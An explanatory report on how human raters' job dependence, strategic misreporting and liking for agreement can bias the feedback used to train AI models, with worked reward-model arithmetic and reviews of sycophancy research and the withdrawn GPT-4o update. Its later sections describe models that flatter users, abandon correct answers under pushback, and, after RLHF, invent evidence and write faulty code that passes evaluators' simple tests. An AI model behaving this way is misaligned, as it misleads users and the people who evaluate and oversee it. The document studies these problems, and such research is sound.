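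That is a lot for one item, since a ten-minute task earns $2.50 at the $15 an hour that was typical in the union survey. But a 2% chance of removal for each bad mark is probably too high for most projects, because a rater with ten bad marks would then have nearly a one in five chance of losing the job. If the chance is one in a thousand, the pressure falls to 60 cents. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for AI raters, and more than one of them may depend on how easily a supplier can replace a rater.

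The pressure probably also varies from item to item. On most items the honest answer is probably the expected one, so a rater loses nothing by being honest. Many suppliers also judge people by their average accuracy. Under a target like the 97% that GlobalLogic reportedly expected, a rater with a spotless record can give an unpopular answer more safely than one who is about to miss the target.

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) gives some idea of how people respond when someone else controls their pay. Participants in an experiment gave their opinions on four topics, covering artistic taste and public policy. Three workers then did a task, and a manager divided unequal payoffs among them. In two versions of the experiment, the workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's. In one of these, the payoffs were random, so agreeing with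 the manager could not increase their pay.

A majority of workers changed their opinions after learning the manager's. Robin and colleagues compared the two versions and found that some people simply liked to agree, but most of the shift was strategic. Workers who had done badly at the task shifted further, much as a rater close to the cut-off might. The strategy was reasonable because, although most managers rewarded the best performers, a significant share rewarded agreement. Managers rewarded agreement less when they knew that workers could change their opinions to suit them.

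The experiment is only a partial guide to rating work. The workers' opinions had nothing to do with their task, and an opinion about art may be easier to give up than a professional judgment. On the other hand, the workers weren't risking months of income.

### Which way the pressure pushes

The formula has no term for the AI system's maker. The rater loses by giving an answer the reviewer dislikes, so the pressure raises a model's ratings only if she expects the reviewer to favour the model.

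Suppose she thinks a reply deserves a 4. If she expects the reviewer to admire the model and want a 6, the $12 pushes her toward leniency. On a project like Lily, where the client is paying people to find faults, she might expect him to want a 2, and the $12 pushes her toward harshness. If he likes bullet points, the money gives her a reason to favour whichever reply has more of them, though conforming to his taste doesn't clearly benefit anyone's model. When she expects him to agree with her, an honest rating lowers her chance of a bad mark, so the pressure supports honesty.

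The direction of any bias among contractors therefore depends on what they think their reviewers want. Employees who test their own company's model are more likely to be lenient, because the colleagues who judge them may be keen to release the model. Some of OpenAI's testers did voice doubts about GPT-4o, however.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters may misreport for reasons unrelated to keeping the job. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), by Hao and Duan, concerns raters who misreport during a language model's training so that the finished model will better suit their own preferences.

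Suppose a developer averages the scores of three raters. One of them thinks a reply deserves a 5 and expects the other two to give it a 3. An honest 5 would make the average about 3.7, so she enters a 7 to raise it to about 4.3, which is closer to the 5 she wants. She exaggerates her disagreement, whereas a rater worried about her job would have hidden it.

The two motives also respond differently to the number of raters and to whether anyone checks their ratings. A rater who wants to steer the model has less reason to misreport when thousands of others are rating, because her score hardly changes the average. The number of raters makes no difference to someone who wants to keep her job, since she has the same reason to please the reviewer. If nobody checked individual ratings, the rater worried about her job could safely be honest, but the one trying to steer the model could exaggerate as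 much as she liked.

The contractor who told Cox they deliberately chose the worst response looks more like someone trying to steer a model, or at least to spoil one. An outside evaluator could plausibly have both motives. Like Morris's good adviser, she may hold back a criticism today to gain more influence over a later, more important release.

### Reasons to answer honestly

Many people dislike lying, and a model that ignores this will predict too much lying. *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies) adds an aversion to lying to the standard economic model of an employer and a worker with private information. If the aversion is strong enough, the employer can offer the contract she would have chosen if she had known everything. If she can't tell who minds lying, some workers will lie.

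Morris also concedes that an adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake has a reason to be honest even if nobody believes her, which makes it more likely that good advisers can set themselves apart from biased ones. In the experiment by Robin and colleagues, people shifted less on opinions they valued more, and were less willing to change an opinion if they had to pay to do it.

Professional pride could work the same way. A doctor who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose would probably want far more than $12 to approve it. She could also show the reviewer why the dose was dangerous, so an honest rating might not put her job at risk.

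Checks can also favour honesty if they reward accuracy. When a gold question has a correct answer and the rater expects to recognise it, the honest answer is also the safe one. Honesty also takes less effort than working out what a reviewer wants, which a rater on a tight time limit may not have time to do. A rater who knows nothing about the reviewer's tastes can't do better than report what she thinks.

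These protections are probably weakest on small matters of taste. A rater who enters a 5 for a reply she would otherwise have given a 4 may not feel that she has lied. She can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that the reviewer has seen more replies than she has.

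## When do biased ratings change what a model learns?

Inflated ratings may have no effect on the trained model. Suppose a rater scores two replies to the same prompt out of seven. She thinks they deserve a 3 and a 5, but enters a 4 and a 6 because she wants to seem positive. The second reply still scores two points higher. If the developer converts her scores into a pairwise preference, the training data are the same as if she had been honest.

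A rater can be more generous about some prompts than others without changing the comparison, as long as she adds the same amount to both replies each time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every reward would fit the data equally well, and the language model would still learn to write the same responses in the later stages of training.

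So leniency does damage only if it favours some replies over others, or if somebody uses the scores without comparing them.

### Where leniency doesn't cancel

Suppose a developer releases a new version if testers give it an average of at least 5 out of 7. The version deserves a 4.6, but every tester adds half a point, so it scores 5.1 and is released. The extra half point would cancel out if the testers had also added it to a second version and the developer compared the two, but here the developer compares a single score with a fixed threshold. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to imitate every reply rated 6 or higher, lenient raters can let in replies that deserved a 5.

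Leniency can also change which system wins when a rater compares a favoured system with a rival. If the favoured system's reply deserves a 4 and the rival's deserves a 5, a rater who adds two points only to the favoured system's reply makes it win, 6 to 5, even though it is weaker. The rater has to know or guess which system wrote each reply, but someone who reads ChatGPT's replies all day could probably guess correctly fairly often. Since developers prefer to train on comparisons between their own models' responses, this bias seems more likely to distort a claim about beating a competitor than training. It could still affect a comparison between an old version and a new one if the raters know which one their colleagues hope to release.

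Lenient ratings can hide differences between replies when the scale has a maximum. If a rater adds a point to every score on a five-point scale but can't go above 5, replies with true scores of 3 and 5 get 4 and 5. The better reply still wins, so a developer who records only the winner isn't affected, but one who also uses the strength of the preference will think the replies were closer than they were. Replies with true scores of 4 and 5 both get 5, so the preference disappears. Lenient raters therefore blur the differences between good replies most, which is a problem for a developer whose model already writes mostly good replies.

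A rater may also favour whichever reply has the style she thinks the reviewer wants, such as bullet points. Only one reply gets the extra credit, so comparing the two doesn't remove the bias, even though the same developer's model wrote both. Of these biases, this one can most clearly change what a model learns, because most of the training feedback comes from pairwise preferences.

### From preferences to rewards

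Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))**

If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It is 73% if A's reward is one point higher and 88% if A's is two points higher. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that best fit raters' choices. If raters choose A with probability p, the reward difference that fits exactly is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

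Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to show how a small bias affects training. Suppose honest raters would split evenly between replies A and B, so the probability of choosing A is 0.50. If 20% of the ratings come from people whose circumstances raise that probability to 0.65, the overall probability becomes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53. The formula then gives a reward difference of about 0.12, instead of the zero that honest ratings would give.

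Reinforcement learning, with its penalty for departing from the starting model, then passes the bias on to the language model. In the ideal case, the biased ratings change the odds of A against B by this factor:

**change in odds = e^(change in reward difference / penalty strength)**

A penalty strength of 0.1 gives e^1.2, so the odds of the favoured reply increase by a factor of about 3.3. The result depends heavily on the penalty. The last column below assumes that the model can write only these two replies and at first writes each half the time.

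| Penalty strength | Odds of the favoured reply multiply by | How often the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model writes the favoured reply exactly as often as the raters chose it. A weaker penalty exaggerates the raters' preference, so a three-point lean in the ratings can become a much larger lean in the model.

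The inputs are again illustrative, and the paper concerns distress, not dependence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain start to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Applying the arithmetic to raters who choose bullet points to please a reviewer would require knowing what share of the ratings they give and how much the pressure changes those ratings. Later rounds of training could also dilute or override the bias.

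The usual test of a reward model might not detect the raters' bias. Developers check whether the model predicts human choices that they kept out of its training. If the same raters made those choices, a model that has learned their bias will score well.

The bias could also spread without any more human ratings. Some developers now have one model judge another's responses, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a biased judge could pass its bias on to a model that the original raters never saw.

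### Why more raters don't help

Collecting more ratings reduces the random error but not a bias that raters share. In the example above, the random error is about 1.6 percentage points with a thousand independent ratings and about 0.16 with a hundred thousand. In both cases, the estimates centre on 53%, not 50%.

People who work for the same supplier may also resemble one another in ways that have nothing to do with this bias. They have the same training, the same guidelines and perhaps the same reviewers. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation that is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all answer identically. They then calculate a "design effect", the factor by which the resemblance shrinks the useful size of a sample:

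**design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation**

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one rating, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same group. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce that to about 25. These correlations are illustrative too, since the paper reports no direct measurement for people who rate AI.

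Correlation leaves the average bias at three points but makes it harder to detect. With 48 independent raters, the random error on the preference is about seven percentage points, so a developer couldn't tell 53% from 50%. One supplier's habits can also noticeably move the result in either direction, because the developer has in effect consulted a few groups rather than a thousand people.

Checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't solve the problem and could make it worse. Raters who all guess what the same reviewer wants will agree more than raters who say what they think. If the supplier drops the people who disagree, it may remove some careless raters, but it will also remove some honest ones.

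### Which biases training amplifies

The worked example has only two replies, but a real model can write any number. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a biased preference more visible across all of a model's responses. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a user's false belief. Earlier work suggests that raters tend to favour such agreement. Much of their mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points.

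Once a reward model has learned from raters, training against it makes a feature more common if responses with that feature are over-represented among those that earn high rewards. When the penalty for changing the model is strong, the feature becomes more common if responses with it earn more on average than those without it. When the penalty is weak, a few responses with extremely high rewards matter more, and they can reverse the result that the averages would predict.

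The feature also has to appear fairly often in the starting model's responses. If training multiplies the odds of a feature by 3.3, one that appeared in 50% of responses will appear in 77%, but one that appeared in 1% will appear in only about 3%. A rater's preference for a style the model almost never uses will therefore have little visible effect, at least in one round of training.

The gap in average reward comes from comparisons between a response that has the feature and one that lacks it. A rater who favours bullet points can't make them more common by choosing between two bulleted replies. A feature can also win most of the comparisons with responses that lack it and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that nine in ten bulleted replies beat plain replies 60% of the time, while the tenth is unreadable and wins only 1% of the time. Bulleted replies then win 54% of comparisons.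 But under the Bradley–Terry model, losing 99% of the time implies a much lower reward, which brings the average for bulleted replies below the average for plain ones.

This exception may not matter much in practice. In the bullet-point example, it makes bullets rarer only if the penalty strength is above about ten, and at that strength the model hardly changes. With a weaker penalty, the ordinary bulleted replies gain more than the messy ones lose, so bullets become more common.

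Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory on public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score.

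They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So the slant in the reward predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

This is good evidence for the last step, from a slanted reward to slanted behaviour, but weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment didn't vary the human ratings. A reward model could score agreement highly because its raters did, or because it is poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, which no developer has.

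Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. This method requires a reliable way to detect the agreement. It would be harder to apply to a bias caused by dependence, because the developer would first have to find out which features raters were favouring to please their reviewers.

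### Harm ratings with a cut-off

Absolute ratings, where raters score each item on its own instead of comparing items, can also go wrong, as in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. In one of their two datasets, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers measured how much each person's scores varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's scores. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half.

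A gap of that size can change a prompt's label when a developer converts scores into labels. If the cut-off for "harmful" is 50, a prompt that should score 55 gets a 42 and is labelled harmless. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters could flip the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Small panels are especially sensitive to which raters are included. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it for 11.

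Some of the inconsistency was extreme. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Consistent raters can also be wrong, for example by always being too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

They also looked for traits that would identify inconsistent raters in advance, but age, education, politics and income explained almost nothing. The income result is somewhat relevant here because a rater with less money might need the work more. However, income is a poor measure of how much someone would lose if one particular job ended, and they measured whether raters were inconsistent, not whether they were trying to please anyone.

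### One rater who exaggerates

The biases described so far affect what a model learns only when many raters share them. A single rater can also do damage if she deliberately misreports her preferences and the developer's method gives her enough influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the finished model to suit their own tastes. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. The paper shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

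Their simplest example has two raters and two replies. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 for each quality, while reply B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, A's ratings total 1 and B's total 0.75, so the developer teaches the model to write replies like A.

Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her reported value for A is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so A's total falls to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The first rater gets a reply worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5, and the second rater gets nothing he wanted.

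Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, for at least one of the two methods, a strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting model nearly worthless to the group. In their proof, all the other raters mildly prefer the same reply. The strategic rater wants a different one, so she claims to care about a feature that her preferred reply happens to have, although nobody, including her, actually cares about it. Her claimed preference is as strong as everyone else's combined, so the model learns to give the reply she wants.

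This result is weak evidence about how much harm a typical contractor could do. The method in the proof estimates a separate reward for each rater and adds the rewards together, so one rater can report preferences as strong as everyone else's combined. Someone who supplies a few dozen of the many thousands of comparisons in an ordinary project probably has far less influence. The paper also has no experiments with real raters.

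Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing all such manipulation can greatly reduce a model's benefit to the group. With ten raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most a tenth of the benefit that the best possible model would give. The proof relies on a classic result about voting. If at least three outcomes are possible, the only non-random rule that no voter can manipulate is to always follow the same voter. The developer could follow one rater and ignore the other nine, which would remove any reason to lie but waste most of the feedback.

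They suggest a compromise that takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature, instead of adding or averaging them as existing methods do. Under certain assumptions, this leaves raters with only a small incentive to misreport, and the incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. In the earlier example, a rater entered a 7 instead of a 5 to raise the average. The other two scores were both 3, so the median would be 3 either way and she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

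A median offers much less protection against raters who are worried about their jobs. Suppose five raters think a reply deserves a 4, but three of them enter a 5 because they expect the reviewer to give it a 5. The average rises to 4.6 and the median to 5.

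## What is known about sycophancy in human feedback?

Raters can also share a bias when none of them is worried about their job. Most people like to hear that they are right, and since 2023 researchers have studied how much this affects the ratings used to train AI systems. Agreeable responses get somewhat better ratings, though the size of the effect depends a lot on who is rating and what they rate. None of the studies below varied what raters stood to lose, so they can't show whether dependence contributed to the effect.

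### Agreement in the preference data

Much of the later research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which showed that five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

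Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of the sycophancy in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, all else being equal.

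Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices, though not always the best. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so agreeing with the user might raise a 50% chance to about 56% at most. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

This analysis didn't separate flattery from agreement that the user deserved. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a response that agrees is simply correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. In two checks, the grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. They then applied it to HH-RLHF and two other sets of human comparisons:

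| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and between 52% and 53% in the third. Training can magnify a preference of that size, so even the small gaps could matter. However, the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which suggests that raters were partly rewarding responses for being right.

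When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The datasets also differed in their raters and instructions. Chatbot Arena is an open website where ordinary users compare two models' responses. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

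On these claims, the crowdworkers approved of sycophantic agreement much less than the website's users did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing work made raters approve of it. This is only weak evidence against an effect of dependence, because the prompts and responses differed too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared high-stakes with low-stakes conversations, but by "stakes" they mean how much the user's claim matters, not what the rater could lose.

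Some sycophancy doesn't come from human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that downplayed those values. Placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models, without further training. Sharma and colleagues found that a version of Claude was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training had probably contributed.

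### Raters who are fooled

A rater may choose an answer that agrees with the user because she believes it is true. Suppose a user writes that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the rater compares a reply that explains why this is false with one that argues persuasively that it is true. If she doesn't know which is right, she has to judge by how convincing they sound.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that endorsed the misconception. To make the endorsement persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. It was therefore probably more convincing than most of the sycophantic replies users saw in 2023.

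The reward model for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This reward model was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments, so its mistakes don't necessarily match those of human raters. Sharma and colleagues therefore also had five crowdworkers judge each pair of endorsement and explained correction. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

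These crowdworkers hadn't written the prompts and didn't hold the misconceptions, so the replies weren't flattering them. They also had no internet access. When they chose a false reply, they most likely believed it, and a search engine would have helped them judge the replies more than job security would have.

Mistakes like these can lead training to reward a model for sounding confident whether or not it is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training and real people. They recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork to check answers about long passages of text, and 10 students to check computer programs. The evaluators judged the model's responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

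For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming. They had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
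|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

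This experiment paid evaluators more for correct judgments. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On the programming task, they earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. Nobody gained by approving a wrong answer, so pressure to approve can't explain why approval rose.

Paying for accuracy didn't prevent the errors either, but everyone on a task was paid under the same scheme, so the experiment can't show whether a larger bonus would have helped. More time might have helped. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long, which was too long to read properly, and ten minutes to judge a program. Raters in the union survey who had too little time to check a chatbot's answer may be in a similar position. The models were small even for 2024, and newer ones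 may mislead people more or less.

Raters can also reinforce a bias without making any mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), the better responses tended to contain the word "AI". People preferred a response with the word to one without it in 36% of pairs, and the reverse in 1%.

### Raters who are flattered

The crowdworkers and freelancers in these experiments judged answers to other people's questions, but chatbot users often judge replies about themselves, which gives flattery a more direct appeal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people, on how users rate flattery. Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* in 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

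In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot was told to treat half of the participants' behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half's as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a single reply.

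Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, the difference was a little under half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and in the original two experiments they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. Participants also became more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

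This is good evidence that people rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side, since participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. However, the other chatbot condemned them, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of condemnation rather than a liking for flattery. A chatbot that gently pointed out the other person's side might have done better than the disapproving one.

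The participants were online survey workers in the United States, and those in the live chats received $4 for about 20 minutes' work. They had no reason to think that a harsh rating would have bad consequences for them. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to people wanting to return to the chatbot after it has flattered them. The experiments don't test whether people who already rely on a chatbot rate it more generously.

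Flattery may influence even raters who know about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

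The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Only the strongest label clearly reduced their ratings of the replies' quality, also by a small amount. None of the labels clearly made people less sure that they had been right or more willing to repair the relationship.

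Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them. That may be slightly too strong, because they had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and their results can't rule out that the stronger labels reduced people's certainty by 0.19 or 0.20. A developer who warned users about flattery before asking for ratings would probably lower a flattering model's scores only a little, and lower scores wouldn't mean that the model had stopped misleading people.

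### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known real case of users rewarding an agreeable model. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and, in a passage quoted on its community forum, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

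In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it had combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. The account doesn't describe a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

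Users' ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. If users prefer responses that agree with them, the more agreeable version has an advantage when versions are compared. Rating every version too generously by the same amount would not have affected the comparison.

OpenAI's other checks also missed the problem. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its standard behaviour tests mostly looked good. Some of the expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about the model's tone and style. They may not have recognised the sycophancy, so their failure to name it doesn't mean they were afraid to.

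Some of the users who rated the update may well have relied on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that many people had begun to depend on it in their daily lives and ask it for deeply personal advice. But the company published no comparison of these users' ratings with those of people who could easily do without it. The case fits the idea that users reward agreement, but it doesn't show whether reliance also made them lenient.

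### One word for several behaviours

The studies above use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured agreement with a user's opinions and mistakes, Cheng and colleagues measured approval of a user's actions, and OpenAI used the term to include encouraging anger and impulsive behaviour. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition.

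The review sorts sycophantic behaviours by whether a model flatters the user's views or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. A paper could count in more than one group. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that openly go along with a user's factual or logical errors. Only 12 covered open praise of a user's abilities or character, and one covered models that subtly lower their standards for a user. The most studied behaviour is therefore the easiest to check against a correct answer, and it may not be the one that raters find most appealing.

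Benchmarks that define sycophancy differently can rank the same model in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues cite one benchmark on which Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested and another on which it was the least. The first measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, while the second measures how it responds to people asking for personal advice. A developer could fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

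Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. Most recognised flattery and unearned praise, while opinions were mixed on softening feedback and avoiding criticism. Contractors who have to mark down flattery, as on Project Lily, may well disagree about the same behaviours. A contractor who accepts a gentle reply that her reviewer considers sycophantic could lose marks even though she wasn't being lenient.

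Dictionaries usually define sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people for one's own benefit. According to Ye and colleagues, most recent research on AI leaves the motive out of its definition because researchers usually can't observe one in a model. The motive matters when raters depend on the AI they rate, because it distinguishes leniency from a sincere liking for flattery.

There is also fairly little research on how people see these behaviours. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues complain that studies call models sycophantic without checking whether people perceive them that way. Some newer studies do ask people, but detecting leniency would also require comparing each rater's official mark with her private opinion, which none of the studies above did.

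### Liking an answer and needing the job

Raters' liking for agreement and their fear of losing work can push ratings in opposite directions. A Project Lily contractor who enjoys a flattering reply still has a reason to follow the guidelines and mark it down if she needs the job. Her dependence on the job then makes the model less sycophantic, at least if the guidelines identify flattery correctly.

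On a project whose reviewers like warm replies, the same contractor would have a reason to rate them highly even if she found them cloying. The training data would then resemble data from people who sincerely enjoy flattery. Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues both found a preference for agreeable responses in a dataset, but a developer can't tell from such a finding whether the raters liked those responses or were trying to satisfy reviewers.

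The experiments show that ratings can favour agreeable or convincing errors even when dependence isn't the cause. Freelancers approved more wrong answers even though approving them cost money, and survey workers preferred a flattering chatbot when their pay didn't depend on it. Dependence may also have an effect of its own.

Flattery may also create dependence. If a sycophantic chatbot makes people want to return, some of them may come to rely on it and then hesitate to criticise it for fear of losing it. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people wanted to return after a single conversation, but didn't follow them long enough to see whether they came to rely on the chatbot or rated it higher over time.

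Researchers could separate liking from dependence with a small change to the live-chat experiment. They could keep the chatbot's replies the same and tell a random half of participants that their ratings might affect whether they got more paid sessions. If those participants gave higher public ratings than the other half but the same private ones, the difference in public ratings would be leniency.

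## Do people rate an AI system more kindly when it asks them or when they rely on it?

The experiments on flattery changed what the chatbot wrote, but people might also rate the same chatbot more kindly because it is the one asking, or because they would hate to lose it. A well-known experiment from the 1990s found that people were polite to a computer that asked about its own performance, but larger and more recent experiments haven't reproduced the result. Reliance is harder to study, since people mostly rely on tools they actually like. A few people now work under AI managers, and some have criticised those managers quite freely to journalists.

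### The computer that asked about itself

Reeves and Nass (1996) claim that people are more positive about a computer when it asks for the rating itself, as they would be with a person. For comparison, if Reeves or Nass phoned a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less positive if somebody else phoned. The claim is part of a broader theory, Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people automatically respond to social cues from a machine as they would to cues from a person, even though they know it is a machine.

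Clifford Nass and his colleagues first published a test of whether people rate a computer more kindly when it asks for the rating itself in 1994. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes the method and a second experiment with similar results. In the first experiment, a computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, then gave a 12-question test. It told everyone they had got eight answers right and praised its own tutoring as it went through the questions. Ten students then rated the computer on that machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper.

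Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands using the original scripts but left out the paper version.

| Experiment | People in the two computer groups | Average rating on the tutor's own machine | Average rating on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

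In the original experiment, the tutoring was the same for everyone, so better teaching can't explain the higher rating. The students who answered on the tutor's own machine also varied less in their answers, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign that they were telling white lies. Heyselaar found no such difference.

The original result was surprising because the computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". The students also used computers every day, and many could program. They had nothing to lose by giving a low rating, so if the effect was real, it came from politeness rather than approval pressure.

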